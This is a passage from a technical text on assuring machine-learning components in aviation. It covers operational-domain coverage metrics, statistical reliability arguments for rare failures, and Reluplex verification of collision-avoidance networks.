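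Narrowing the operating conditions can greatly reduce the number of tests when there are few inputs. If the battery monitor only had to work from 15 to 25 °C, three of the fifteen temperature tests would be enough. Narrowing helps less when there are many inputs, because halving the range of all 25 would still leave about 3 × 10¹⁷ cells of the original size. Removing a whole source of variation is more effective, for example by approving the runway network only for one airport, in daylight, on dry concrete.

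Limiting the operating conditions in the specification makes intent harder to support, because the stakeholders need a flight recorder that keeps running after a power failure in the cold. A monitor that works only at room temperature could have excellent data and still not meet that need. Burton and McDermid use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification says. Every condition that an applicant deletes from the specification to make the data look complete widens this gap, unless the stakeholders don't need the system to work in that condition.

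Excluding a condition from the operational design domain (ODD) does not prevent it from occurring. A downpour can begin while the aircraft is rolling, for example. Someone therefore has to show that the component will not meet the excluded condition, or that the system will detect it and respond safely. This is easiest when the limit is a quantity that the aircraft already measures. The requirements in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* make the component mark its output as invalid whenever its inputs are outside the ODD, and those inputs are flight parameters that it already receives. A limit such as "no fresh tar on the runway" is harder to handle because the aircraft has no instrument that measures tar.

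## How coverage of operating conditions is measured

Even if an applicant defines the operating conditions narrowly, someone has to measure how well the data cover them. EASA, the European aviation regulator, has published guidance on what it expects. In 2026, researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) proposed three methods meant to quantify such expectations.

### What EASA asks for

EASA's concept paper on machine learning, Issue 02 of 2024, applies to systems that assist people or cooperate with them. It consists of numbered objectives, most with suggestions for meeting them. Two objectives near the end of development concern coverage:

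- DM-08 is about the data. The applicant confirms that the ODD and the datasets are appropriate, which includes checking that the test data cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness".
- LM-16 is about the trained model. The applicant confirms that its verification is complete, which includes evaluating performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters". The checks on stability, meaning that small disturbances such as sensor noise do not upset the output, should cover the whole ODD.

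EASA does not define the "necessary level". For completeness, it suggests dividing the range of each parameter into intervals, which splits the ODD into boxes, and counting the data points in each box. For representativeness, it suggests statistical tests that compare, for example, the altitudes in the data with those expected in operation. It warns that such tests may be too shallow for images, since nobody can list every possible background. It wants applicants to set the requirements for a technique before using it, so that they don't just justify whatever data they have. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, from a research project on these questions, offers a grid for selecting methods.

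The concept paper is guidance, not law, but EASA said in 2023 that it was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. EASA (2026) proposed Issue 03 in June, adding reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, and took comments until 12 August. It is developing formal rules separately. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA published its first proposal for these rules in November 2025 and closed the comment period in March 2026, but had not yet responded to the comments in September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation.

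SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are jointly writing an industry standard for developing and assuring aeronautical systems that use machine learning, which they call ARP6983 and ED-324, respectively. A draft went out for comment in August 2025. That month, SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In June 2026, EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development.

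### Boxes and pairs

A small example shows the difference between covering the whole ODD and covering all pairs. Suppose an engineer describes the conditions for the runway network by four parameters (light, sideways position, heading and water on the runway) and divides each into five bins. This gives 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 combinations, so covering them all takes at least 625 tests.

Covering every pair of values takes only 25. Four parameters form six pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, which makes 150 in all. Each test covers six of them. With the bins numbered from 0 to 4, this recipe covers all 150 without repeating any:

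```
For every a from 0 to 4 and every b from 0 to 4:
    light    = a
    position = b
    heading  = remainder of (a + b)  divided by 5
    water    = remainder of (a + 2b) divided by 5
```

Any two of the four numbers determine *a* and *b*, so every pair of values occurs in exactly one test. Similar methods exist for other levels of coverage.

| What the tests must include | Fewest tests | Share of the 625 boxes tested |
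|---|---|---|
| Every value of each parameter | 5 | 0.8% |
| Every pair of values | 25 | 4% |
| Every combination of three values | 125 | 20% |
| Every combination of four values | 625 | 100% |

In this example, light 0 is low sun, position 0 is the far left of the runway, water 0 is dry and water 4 is standing water. The 25 tests include low sun at the far left, low sun with standing water, and standing water at the far left. No test combines all three, because the only test with low sun at the far left has a dry runway. If the network fails only when all three coincide, the tests achieve full pair coverage without revealing the failure. Burton and McDermid's worry about complicated interactions applies to this kind of failure.

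Counting pairs is attractive because it remains practical when there are too many boxes to cover. With ten bins for each input, the battery network has 10²⁵ boxes but only 30,000 pairs of values, and one test covers 300 of them.

### Comparing the data with an expected distribution

Neither count measures whether the data contain conditions in the right proportions. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (August 2026) therefore proposes a two-stage check. Developers first compare the distribution of each parameter with a target, then look for missing combinations. They work in this order because any data they add to correct a distribution also change which combinations are present.

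In the paper, the DLR team applied the first stage to two experimental collision-avoidance systems. The vertical one (VCAS) advises a pilot to climb or descend, and the horizontal one (HCAS) advises a turn. The data, 1.97 million rows for each system, came from earlier simulations of aircraft on a collision course. The team divided most parameters into 100 bins but used 20 for the intruder's speed, which varies little.

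Each parameter needs a target distribution. The preferred source is real traffic, followed by simulation, then an assumption based on physics, then expert opinion. For this demonstration, the team relied on expert knowledge and engineering assumptions, such as that an aircraft's vertical speed follows a bell curve and that the time left until closest approach is evenly spread.

A parameter passes if every bin contains at least one sample and two measures of mismatch are low enough. If P is the share of samples that the target assigns to a bin, and Q is the share that the data have there, the measures are:

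```
D = sum over all bins of  P × log(P / Q)
V = square root of [ sum over all bins of  (Q − P)² / P ]
```

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and V is a version of Cramér's V. Both are zero for a perfect match. The team counts a parameter as failed when D reaches 0.5 or V reaches 0.4. It chose these limits itself because EASA sets none.

| Parameter | Bins filled | D | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS: relative altitude | 89.65% | 1.04 | 0.17 |
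| VCAS: own vertical speed | 64.35% | 1.55 | 0.24 |
| VCAS: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.0013 |
| HCAS: distance to intruder | 100% | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| HCAS: bearing of intruder | 99.41% | 1.12 | 0.28 |
| HCAS: relative heading | 95.29% | 1.16 | 0.56 |
| HCAS: intruder speed | 100% | 0.044 | 0.020 |
| HCAS: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0019 | 0.0060 |

Four of the eight parameters pass. The altitude result shows why counting bins is not enough. The data fill nearly 90 per cent of the bins, but in most of the simulated encounters the difference in altitude is under 500 feet, while the target spreads the differences over 2,800 feet either way. The target may be wrong, since the paper notes that realistic encounters concentrate at small differences in altitude. Until someone derives the targets from traffic records, a poor score could be due to either poor data or a badly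 guessed target.

D also depends on how empty bins are handled. An empty bin would make D infinite, so the team treats each one as holding one millionth of the samples. If the target is spread evenly over 100 bins and the data evenly over only 93 of them, D is about 0.58, a fail, while V is 0.27, which the team calls moderate. With an assumed share of one in a thousand, D would fall to 0.10 and count as good. The team acknowledges this dependence and uses one value for all parameters, which makes the results comparable but doesn't justify the choice of value.

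The published figure of 64.35 per cent can't come from counting 100 bins, so the team must have calculated it some other way. The published values of V also look too low. The team dropped the chi-squared test, one of those EASA suggests, because with so many rows it rejected even the nearly perfect match for time to closest approach. But the chi-squared statistic is the number of samples times V², which here is at most about 3, and with 100 bins the test rejects only above about 123. The team may have divided by the number of bins minus one an extra time before taking the square root. If so, the true values would be about ten times higher, and altitude, vertical speed and bearing would fail on V as they do on D.

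A larger limitation is that this stage examines one parameter at a time. Suppose a battery laboratory fills ten temperature bins and ten current bins evenly, but always raises temperature and current together. Each parameter matches an even target distribution, but 90 of the 100 combinations of temperature and current are empty.

### Counting the combinations that matter

In the second stage, developers look for such gaps. Stefani and colleagues had published a method for this in April. Much of the work is deciding which boxes need a data point. Developers group related parameters (such as the type and intensity of rain), work out how the remaining parameters depend on each other, remove combinations that are impossible or harmless, and count the rest.

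Their example is again VCAS, with somewhat different ranges. They divide the relative altitude into 100 bins, the vertical speed of each aircraft into 32, the time to closest approach into 60 one-second bins, and the system's previous advice into its nine possible values. This gives 55,296,000 boxes. They then collapse the previous advice and the intruder's vertical speed into one bin each, which leaves 192,000.

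Physics removes more. A near collision means a vertical separation of less than 100 feet, the intruder flies level, and the aircraft can climb or descend by at most 3,200 feet a minute, or 53.3 feet a second. With *t* seconds left, a near collision is therefore possible only if the difference in altitude is no more than:

```
h_max(t) = 100 + 53.3 × t feet, up to the ODD's limit of 1,500 feet
```

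Ten seconds before the closest approach, any box wholly above 633 feet is irrelevant. Stefani and colleagues also remove every encounter in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically, which leaves 76,416 boxes.

| | Boxes | Boxes with data | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the physical limits | 192,000 | 6,455 | 3.36% |
| After the physical limits | 76,416 | 2,001 | 2.62% |

The data are again 1.97 million rows from the group's earlier simulations, which were not designed for coverage. They fill at least 64 per cent of the bins for each parameter taken separately, but fewer than 3 per cent of the relevant combinations. The method lists the empty combinations, so developers can simulate the missing encounters and measure coverage again.

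Stefani and colleagues say that their reduction discards no combination that matters for safety. Their claim holds for the altitude limit, because no advice could bring the aircraft together in time, but it is less convincing for aircraft that are moving apart. An aircraft that is below the intruder and descending is safe only as long as the network doesn't advise a climb. That advice would create a danger in a box that the method had removed.

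The two collapsed parameters leave larger gaps. The previous advice is one of the state variables the system uses to choose its new advice, but data containing only one of that variable's nine values could still get a full score. The intruder's vertical speed is held fixed, so even full coverage would give a regulator no information about intruders that climb or descend.

### Drawing the domain around the data

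Both methods assume that engineers have already written down the parameters and their limits. This is difficult for complex environments, especially where one parameter limits another. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, January 2026), also from DLR, instead derives the ODD from recorded data.

Their algorithm places a bell-shaped function on each recorded condition, with the value 1 at the record itself and values approaching 0 further away. It combines them into one score for any condition x:

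```
affinity(x) = 1 − (1 − a1(x)) × (1 − a2(x)) × ... × (1 − aN(x))
```

Here a1 to aN are the functions for the N records. The distance between neighbouring records determines the width of the bells, so they merge where records are dense. A condition belongs to the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold. Developers set the threshold using held-back records, for example so that only about 10 per cent of future records of the same kind would fall outside the ODD. If they also have examples of conditions that must stay outside, the algorithm narrows the nearby bells until the affinity of those examples is low enough.

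Christensen and colleagues tested this method on two systems whose ODD they already knew, using 622,110 distinct VCAS records and 385,925 HCAS records. They generated a million check points for each system. More than 99 per cent of the points the method accepted were inside the known ODD, but it accepted only 59 per cent of the VCAS points and 46 per cent of the HCAS points that were inside it.

Even these figures may be too high, because half the check points were slightly shifted copies of the records. For VCAS, about 789,000 check points lay inside the known ODD. If all 500,000 shifted copies were among them, they would make up 63 per cent of those points, a larger share than the method accepted in total. The method may therefore have recovered little of the ODD beyond the area immediately around the records.

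The method is better at showing where data are missing. Christensen and colleagues cut a region out of the VCAS data. A convex hull, the tightest envelope around the data without dents or holes, wrongly accepted 55 per cent of the points in that region. The new method accepted 4.2 per cent, and 0.55 per cent when it was given the region's points as examples to exclude.

However, using the result as the ODD makes a coverage check almost circular. If the records contain no night landings, the derived ODD will exclude night, and the data will still cover it well. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their ODD omits valid conditions absent from the records and includes unsafe conditions present in them. It would be better to compare the derived region with the ODD that engineers wrote from the stakeholders' needs. Any condition in the written ODD but outside the derived region needs more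 data.

### From a full score to safe behaviour

A score of 100 per cent for box coverage supports a single premise, K2 in the list below. To conclude that the component behaves safely at every point in the ODD, an engineer needs three more:

```
K1  Every point in the ODD lies in one of the boxes
K2  Every box contains at least one test point
K3  The component behaves safely at every test point
K4  If the component behaves safely at the test points in a box,
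    it behaves safely at every point in that box
```

The claim follows deductively from these four premises. Test results support K3. K1 is false if the engineers removed boxes that belong to the ODD, unless they show separately that the component is safe in those boxes. K4 is the hardest premise to support because it covers all the untested variation inside a box.

In the VCAS example, a box spans 30 feet of altitude, 200 feet a minute of vertical speed and one second of time. Over the 40 seconds before the closest approach, a difference of 200 feet a minute adds up to 133 feet. Of two encounters in the same box, one can therefore end in a collision and the other with the aircraft more than 100 feet apart. They may need different advice, and a single test can't show that the network gives the right advice in both.

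K4 is even harder to support for the runway network, because images in the same box can differ in ways that the four parameters don't describe, such as a rubber mark or a shadow.

Pair coverage needs an even stronger premise. In the example with 625 boxes, K2 is false for 600 of them, so the applicant would have to argue that a network safe in the 25 tested boxes is also safe in the other 600. That would be reasonable if failures never depended on three or more parameters at once, but a neural network combines all its inputs, and there is no obvious reason to expect its failures to meet this condition.

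Engineers can support K4 by limiting how fast the component's error changes, or by proving a property for the whole box. Testing a thousand random points in each box instead of one would not establish K4, but it would give a probable upper limit on how often the component fails there.

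## Statistical premises in place of full coverage

Testing random points inside a box gives a probable limit on how often the component fails there. The same method works for the whole range of operating conditions if the applicant makes a weaker claim:

```
Old claim:  The component is correct in all foreseeable
            operating conditions.
New claim:  On an input that arises in use, the component
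            fails with probability at most p.
```

A fixed network always gives the same answer to the same image, so the randomness in the new claim comes from which image the camera takes next. The claim therefore depends on the operational profile, the probability distribution of inputs the component receives in use. The failure probability is the total probability, under that profile, of the inputs the component gets wrong.

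Test results support the new claim if five premises are true:

```
T1  The testers drew the test inputs from the operational profile
T2  They drew each input independently of the others
T3  They knew the right answer for every test input
T4  The model in service is the model they tested
T5  The profile in service is still the one they drew from
```

These premises avoid the part of B2 that may be impossible to guarantee. The tests can leave gaps between samples and miss a whole condition if it is rare enough in use. Nobody has to list the conditions either. If the testers pick real landings at random, fresh tar will appear in the tests about as often as it does on runways, whether or not an engineer thought of it. Testing in a simulator loses this advantage because a simulator produces only the conditions that someone programmed.

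### Counting tests without a failure

If a component fails each test with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers choose a small number *a*, the risk they will take that a component this bad passes by luck, and solve for n:

```
(1 − p)^n = a
        n = ln(a) / ln(1 − p),  rounded up
```

With *a* = 0.05, which statisticians call 95 per cent confidence, the answer is close to 3/p.

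| Failure probability to rule out | Failure-free tests at 95% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 10⁻⁹ | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion |

The 95 per cent confidence figure means that a component with a failure probability of 0.001 or more would pass all 2,995 tests at most 5 per cent of the time. The chance that a component which has passed them has a failure probability below 0.001 need not be 95 per cent, because it also depends on how likely that was before the tests.

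A test plan that allows for failures needs more tests. For p = 0.001, allowing one failure raises the number from 2,995 to about 4,740. If the builders retrain the network to remove the failure, T4 no longer holds for the earlier tests and the count starts again from zero.

The number of tests the formula requires does not depend on how many inputs the network has. The runway network, with 128 pixel values, needs the same 2,995 tests as a network with one input. Putting a sample in every box would have taken 10¹²⁸ samples.

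Testers can easily break T2 without noticing. Suppose they take 3,000 images from 100 landings, one second apart. If the images from each landing are so alike that the network gets either all or none of them right, the testers effectively have 100 tests. A clean result then supports a limit of about 0.03, not 0.001. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier work in which small departures from independence significantly affected the conclusions.

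### Why training results cannot serve as the tests

Training images are usually far more plentiful than test images, so it is tempting to use the results on them as evidence. The quantity of interest is the generalisation error, which is the failure rate on new inputs from the same distribution. For a model that was fixed before anyone drew the n test inputs, a general result called Hoeffding's inequality gives this bound with confidence 1 − a:

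```
generalisation error ≤ failure rate in the tests
                       + square root of [ ln(1/a) / (2n) ]
```

If the developers used the same data to choose among N candidate models, they must replace ln(1/a) with ln(N/a) to allow for the chance that the chosen model did well on those data by luck.

The runway dataset has 26,396 test images. If they were independent and nobody had used them before, the margin at 95 per cent confidence would be 0.75 percentage points. Using them to choose among 100 designs would raise the margin to 1.2 points.

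Training selects one of all the possible settings of the weights. With roughly 2,300 weights of 32 bits each, the number of possible settings, N, is about 2 to the power 73,600. Even if all 179,327 training images were independent, the margin between the error rate on those images and the error rate on new ones would be 38 percentage points, so a network that got every training image right might still fail on more than a third of new ones. Sharper bounds exist, but they still depend on a premise about where the data came from. Using fresh qualification data is much simpler for a regulator.

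### Failures too rare to test for

The statistical approach is hard to apply at level A because it would require three billion tests. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. Testers would expect to wait 1.14 million years for one unit to fail. Repairing the software after each failure and extrapolating the improvement does not help enough. For one experimental program, they calculated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that the last would take 340,000 years to appear.

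They found one exception, a system that receives inputs rarely but whose tests run quickly. If the system receives one input a day in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so the exception does not apply to them.

A modern computer can easily run three billion images through a network with 2,300 weights, but it is hard to get that many independent images of real landings, each labelled with the right answer. If one landing counts as one test and a flight lasts 90 minutes, a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour needs about 2 billion landings without a failure. That is at least twice as many as all aircraft of one type make in their operational life. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible,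 but leaves doubt about whether the test equipment, and the method for deciding which answers are right, can be trusted.

The same two researchers had given a Bayesian version of the argument in 1993. A Bayesian starts with a probability distribution over possible failure rates, called a prior, and revises it as evidence arrives. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed that an observer who starts with no information and sees t₀ hours without a failure should believe this about the next t hours:

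```
P(no failure in the next t hours) = t0 / (t0 + t)
```

Without favourable prior evidence, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has about a one in a thousand chance of surviving another million. An observer who starts with favourable evidence can be more optimistic, but that evidence has to be very strong. For example, an observer who wants to conclude from a thousand-hour test that the system has an even chance of reaching a million hours needs almost all of that confidence before the test begins.

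A development method's good record could be one source of such belief. If a method has succeeded on all n earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92 per cent, which is far from certainty. The estimate also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones.

Later Bayesian work tries to use prior evidence without exaggerating it. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with them. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, apply this to a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a vehicle's driving. The assessor begins 90 per cent confident that the failure probability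 is at most t = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, and wants to become 95 per cent confident in some looser limit b. After n decisions without a failure, the lowest confidence consistent with these beliefs is:

```
          0.9 × (1 − t)^n
-----------------------------------
0.9 × (1 − t)^n  +  0.1 × (1 − b)^n
```

For b = 10⁻⁹, confidence reaches 95 per cent after about 840 million decisions. That is less than a third of the 3 billion needed without prior evidence, but it is still huge, and it requires the assessor to be 90 per cent confident before the first test. It is hard to see what evidence about a trained network would justify that much prior confidence.

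The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. If the assessor has justified a minimum for the total failure probability but not for each kind of failure, a single failure can reduce confidence in the monitor to zero. This is because the most pessimistic prior can assign zero probability to a good monitor failing in the way just observed. No number of later successes can then restore confidence. If the assessor has justified a minimum for each kind, a finite number of successes can restore it.

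An assessor whose records do not show which kind of failure occurred can also recover. Salako and Muhammad treat this as a warning, because the less detailed record supports the more optimistic conclusion, even though the assessor used it conservatively.

The limit on what testing can show depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. Littlewood and Strigini complain that others have credited them with setting a fixed limit. They suggest that where a requirement is out of reach, society could accept a less strict one at first, as an openly made decision about risk. For a component at level D, or one with a reliable backup, a few thousand tests may support a useful claim.

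### Building the failure rate from cells

A plain count of passed and failed tests leaves out how the network behaves around each test. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) includes this behaviour in a reliability model for classifiers. It demonstrates the model on a problem posed by Siemens Mobility, in which a classifier assigns one of two labels to points in a square.

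1. They divide the square into cells so small that every point in a cell should have the same right answer. The closest points with different labels suggested a limit of 0.004013, so they made the cells 0.004 wide, which gives 250 × 250 of them.
2. They estimate how likely an input is to fall in each cell by placing a smooth bump of probability on every recorded point and adding up the bumps.
3. They estimate the error in each cell by testing random points inside it. If the cell contains recorded points, their label is the right answer. If it contains none, the classifier's own majority vote serves as the right answer. If it contains points with different labels, they set the error to 1.
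4. They multiply each cell's probability of use by its error and add up the products:

```
failure probability = use(1) × error(1) + use(2) × error(2) + ...
```

Suppose three cells have probabilities of use of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and errors of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.2. The sum of the errors, weighted by use, is 0.0007 + 0.0025 + 0.01 = 0.0132. The rarest cell contributes about three-quarters of it, so a mistake in estimating how often that cell occurs would affect the sum most.

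Dong and colleagues report these results for the Siemens problem and two other artificial datasets:

| Dataset | Test error | Plain average over cells | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens problem | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

On the Siemens problem, the estimate is higher than the plain average because inputs are most common in the middle of the square, where the classifier makes most of its mistakes.

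The gap between the test error and the estimate is harder to explain, because both figures estimate the same probability if the test data come from the operational profile, as the model assumes. Yet for the sparse data, one is nearly ten times the other. Dong and colleagues take the low error within cells as a sign that the classifier is robust. A less reassuring explanation is that, in the third step, if the classifier is consistently wrong in a cell with no recorded points, its own vote makes the wrong answer count as right. This is consistent with the gap being widest for the sparse data and narrowest for the dense data.

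The published upper bounds are also doubtful. The formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, but the bounds in the results equal the estimate plus 1.96 times the listed variance. If the listed variances are correctly labelled, the 97.5 per cent bound for the Siemens problem should be about 0.88 per cent, not 0.49 per cent.

Images have too many dimensions to divide into a grid of cells, so the team trained a second network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, estimated the profile in that smaller space, and tested only a random sample of small regions around known images. They tried this on handwritten digits, small photographs, a simulated underwater robot that recognises objects such as pipes, and a real wheeled robot that reads traffic signs. Training on deliberately disturbed images lowered the estimated failure probability in the first three cases. On the wheeled robot,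 the same training cut the detector's mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the team warns that such a trade-off can reduce reliability.

They acknowledge that the data may not represent the operational profile, because developers often collect equal numbers of each class. The model also assumes that the estimates for different cells are independent, which they call "hard to justify in practice", that inputs are evenly spread within a cell, and that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell. They list learning the profile of high-dimensional inputs from sparse data as an open difficulty. The method therefore extracts more from each recorded point than the plain count does, but it needs T1 just as much.

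### Adding the chance of use outside the scope

Test results apply only to the conditions that the testers sampled. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) put a number on the chance that the component is somewhere else, and combine it with four other quantities. Their example is a detector that may miss at most 0.2 per cent of stop signs on public roads in Germany without giving a warning. In slightly simplified notation, the argument is:

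```
P(unsafe miss) ≤ (m + w) × (1 − o − d) + o × (1 − s)

m  upper limit on the miss rate, from tests
w  share of test images with a wrong label
o  chance that the detector is outside its intended scope
d  share of misses that a runtime check catches
s  share of out-of-scope uses that the system detects
```

The formula makes two worst-case assumptions: the detector always fails outside its scope, and every wrong label hides a miss. Adding the quantities one at a time changes how good the test result has to be:

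| What the argument takes into account | Highest acceptable m |
|---|---|
| Tests alone | 0.0020 |
| The detector is out of scope 0.05% of the time | 0.0015 |
| A runtime check catches at least 30% of misses | 0.0021 |
| The system detects 49.5% of out-of-scope uses | 0.0025 |
| 0.1% of the labels are wrong | 0.0015 |

With 100,000 test images and 99.99 per cent confidence, the first row allows 148 misses. If the argument covers only tests and wrong labels, the limit is 63, so imperfect labels reduce the number of permitted misses by more than half.

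Under this formula, no test set, however large, can bring the total below o × (1 − s), and wrong labels add another lower limit. At the label error rate in this example, the argument could not show that the network meets a target of 10⁻⁹, even if the network were perfect.

The evidence for o is also weaker than the rest. Kläs and colleagues say that o usually cannot be derived from statistics alone, so experts have to estimate it pessimistically. They are more sceptical about s for general detectors of unfamiliar inputs, because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the scope. In the example, all of the 49.5 per cent comes from a satellite position check that detects whether the car has left Germany. Engineers can evaluate this check much more easily than a general detector.

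Their overall confidence level needs a small correction. The limits on m and d each carry a doubt of one in 10,000, and the conclusion can fail if either limit is wrong. Adding the doubts gives a total of up to two in 10,000, before any doubt about the experts.

### The profile premise and what an average hides

Engineers can address most of the five premises before the component enters service by freezing the model, taking one image per landing and having several people label each image. The hardest premises to support are that the tests match the operational profile (T1) and that this match continues in service (T5), because they concern landings that have not happened yet. A new aircraft type has no landings to sample, and records from an older type help only if the new one will fly to similar places at similar times with a similar camera.

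A statistical argument can tolerate a moderate mismatch between the tests and actual use. If no kind of input is more than k times as common in use as in the tests, the failure probability in use is at most k times the upper bound from the tests. An applicant who suspects that fog may be twice as common in use as in the tests can therefore compensate by running about twice as many tests. No finite k covers a condition that occurs in use but that the tests could never have included.

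Even if the test landings perfectly match operating conditions, the claimed failure rate is an average. Suppose the runway network fails on every landing with a certain pattern of shadows, which occurs on one landing in 10,000, and never fails otherwise. The claim that it fails at most once in 1,000 landings is true. A test of 2,995 random landings has a 74 per cent chance of including none with those shadows, so it would probably not reveal the failure. At an airport where the pattern occurs on one landing in 20, the network would fail on 5 per cent of landings.

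Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, report an average from real driving images that barely reflects performance in a condition rare in those images. Their detector found 16,101 of 24,650 people, or 65 per cent, and it found the same percentage in clear daylight. In fog at dawn or dusk it found 5 of 22 people, from which their method estimates a rate of 25 per cent, with a wide margin. The overall figure would still have been 65 per cent if the detector had found all 22 of those people or none of them.

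Herd and colleagues propose estimating performance separately for each situation, then weighting the estimates by how often the situations occur. The overall figure stays the same, but its stated uncertainty is about 21 times as large because it includes doubt about performance in rare situations and about how common they are. Engineers can also see where to collect more data or restrict use, and they can update the estimates from field data. The result depends on sorting images into the right situations. When the researchers deliberately moved even a few clear-day results into the foggy group, the detector looked noticeably better in fog.

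Separate estimates require some of the testing that a single average avoids. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.001 in each of eight situations takes about 24,000 failure-free tests in total. Doing the same for the 1,728 combinations of weather, light and damage in the AMLAS stop-sign example takes about 5.2 million. The groups also have to separate the dangerous condition from the others. The runway network's weakness at night shows up only because someone sorted the images by time of day, and an average over all dry, sunlit landings would hide a failure caused by fresh tar.

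## Proof over a whole region of inputs

A proof over a region of inputs supports a stricter claim than a low average failure rate. It establishes that the network satisfies the chosen property for every input in the region, including untested ones.

Programs called verifiers search for such proofs. An engineer supplies the trained weights, a region (usually a lower and an upper limit for each input) and a property that the output must have. Unless it runs out of time, the verifier then produces either a proof or a counterexample, which is an input in the region whose output violates the property.

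### A network small enough to check by hand

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, introduce their verifier with a network that has one input, x, and two hidden units. Each is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive value unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero:

```
h1 = max(0, x)
h2 = max(0, −x)
y  = h1 + h2
```

They describe the output as always equal to the input, but these equations give the absolute value of x. This error doesn't affect their example, where x is never negative.

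Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y is at most 1.5 for every x from −1 to 1. The method that needs the least computation is to carry the limits on x through the network. Both h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This range is too loose to prove the property because the calculation allows h1 and h2 to equal 1 at the same time, which doesn't happen for any x.

Splitting into cases solves this:

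```
x from 0 to 1:    h1 = x,   h2 = 0,    so y = x,   at most 1
x from −1 to 0:   h1 = 0,   h2 = −x,   so y = −x,  at most 1
```

Every x in the region falls under one of these cases, so the property holds for all of them. If the engineer had asked for y to be at most 0.8, the search would have found a counterexample such as x = 0.9.

Sloping bounds give the same answer here without a split. Between −1 and 1, h1 is never above the straight line (x + 1)/2, and h2 is never above (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1, so y is at most 1. Sloping bounds work better than fixed limits because they reflect how h1 rises as h2 falls. In larger networks these bounds are often too loose on their own, so modern verifiers combine them with splitting.

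Verifying a network with n ReLUs can require up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Katz and colleagues show that this verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. But one split often settles other units, just as fixing the sign of x settled both h1 and h2. In their experiments, splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

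### Collision-avoidance networks

The networks that imitate the ACAS Xu tables suit this method because their inputs are few and physical. Each network receives the distance to an intruding aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. Two more quantities, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advice, determine which of 45 networks the system uses. Each network has 300 ReLUs and scores five options: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn. The system advises the option with the lowest score. Together the networks take up less than 3 megabytes and replace a table of more than 2 gigabytes.

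Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores below a fixed limit | True for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | True for 1 network, false for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | True for all 42 networks checked |
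| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | True for the 1 network checked |
| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer for the 1 network checked |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for the 1 network checked |

The counterexample to the last property took about 11 hours to find. It confirmed a disagreement with the original table that simulations had already shown, and the team planned to retrain the network. Retraining changes the weights, so engineers have to repeat every earlier proof for that network.

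The team, however, judged the behaviour of the 35 networks that failed the second property acceptable, because these networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. That may be right, but it means the property was a poor statement of what the engineers wanted, so a counterexample can be a sign of a badly chosen property as easily as of a dangerous network.

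In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) chose a property closer to safety. They worked out the regions in which each piece of advice is safe, then used Reluplex to check whether a network ever gave advice outside that advice's safe region. They found thousands of counterexamples for a notional collision-avoidance system.

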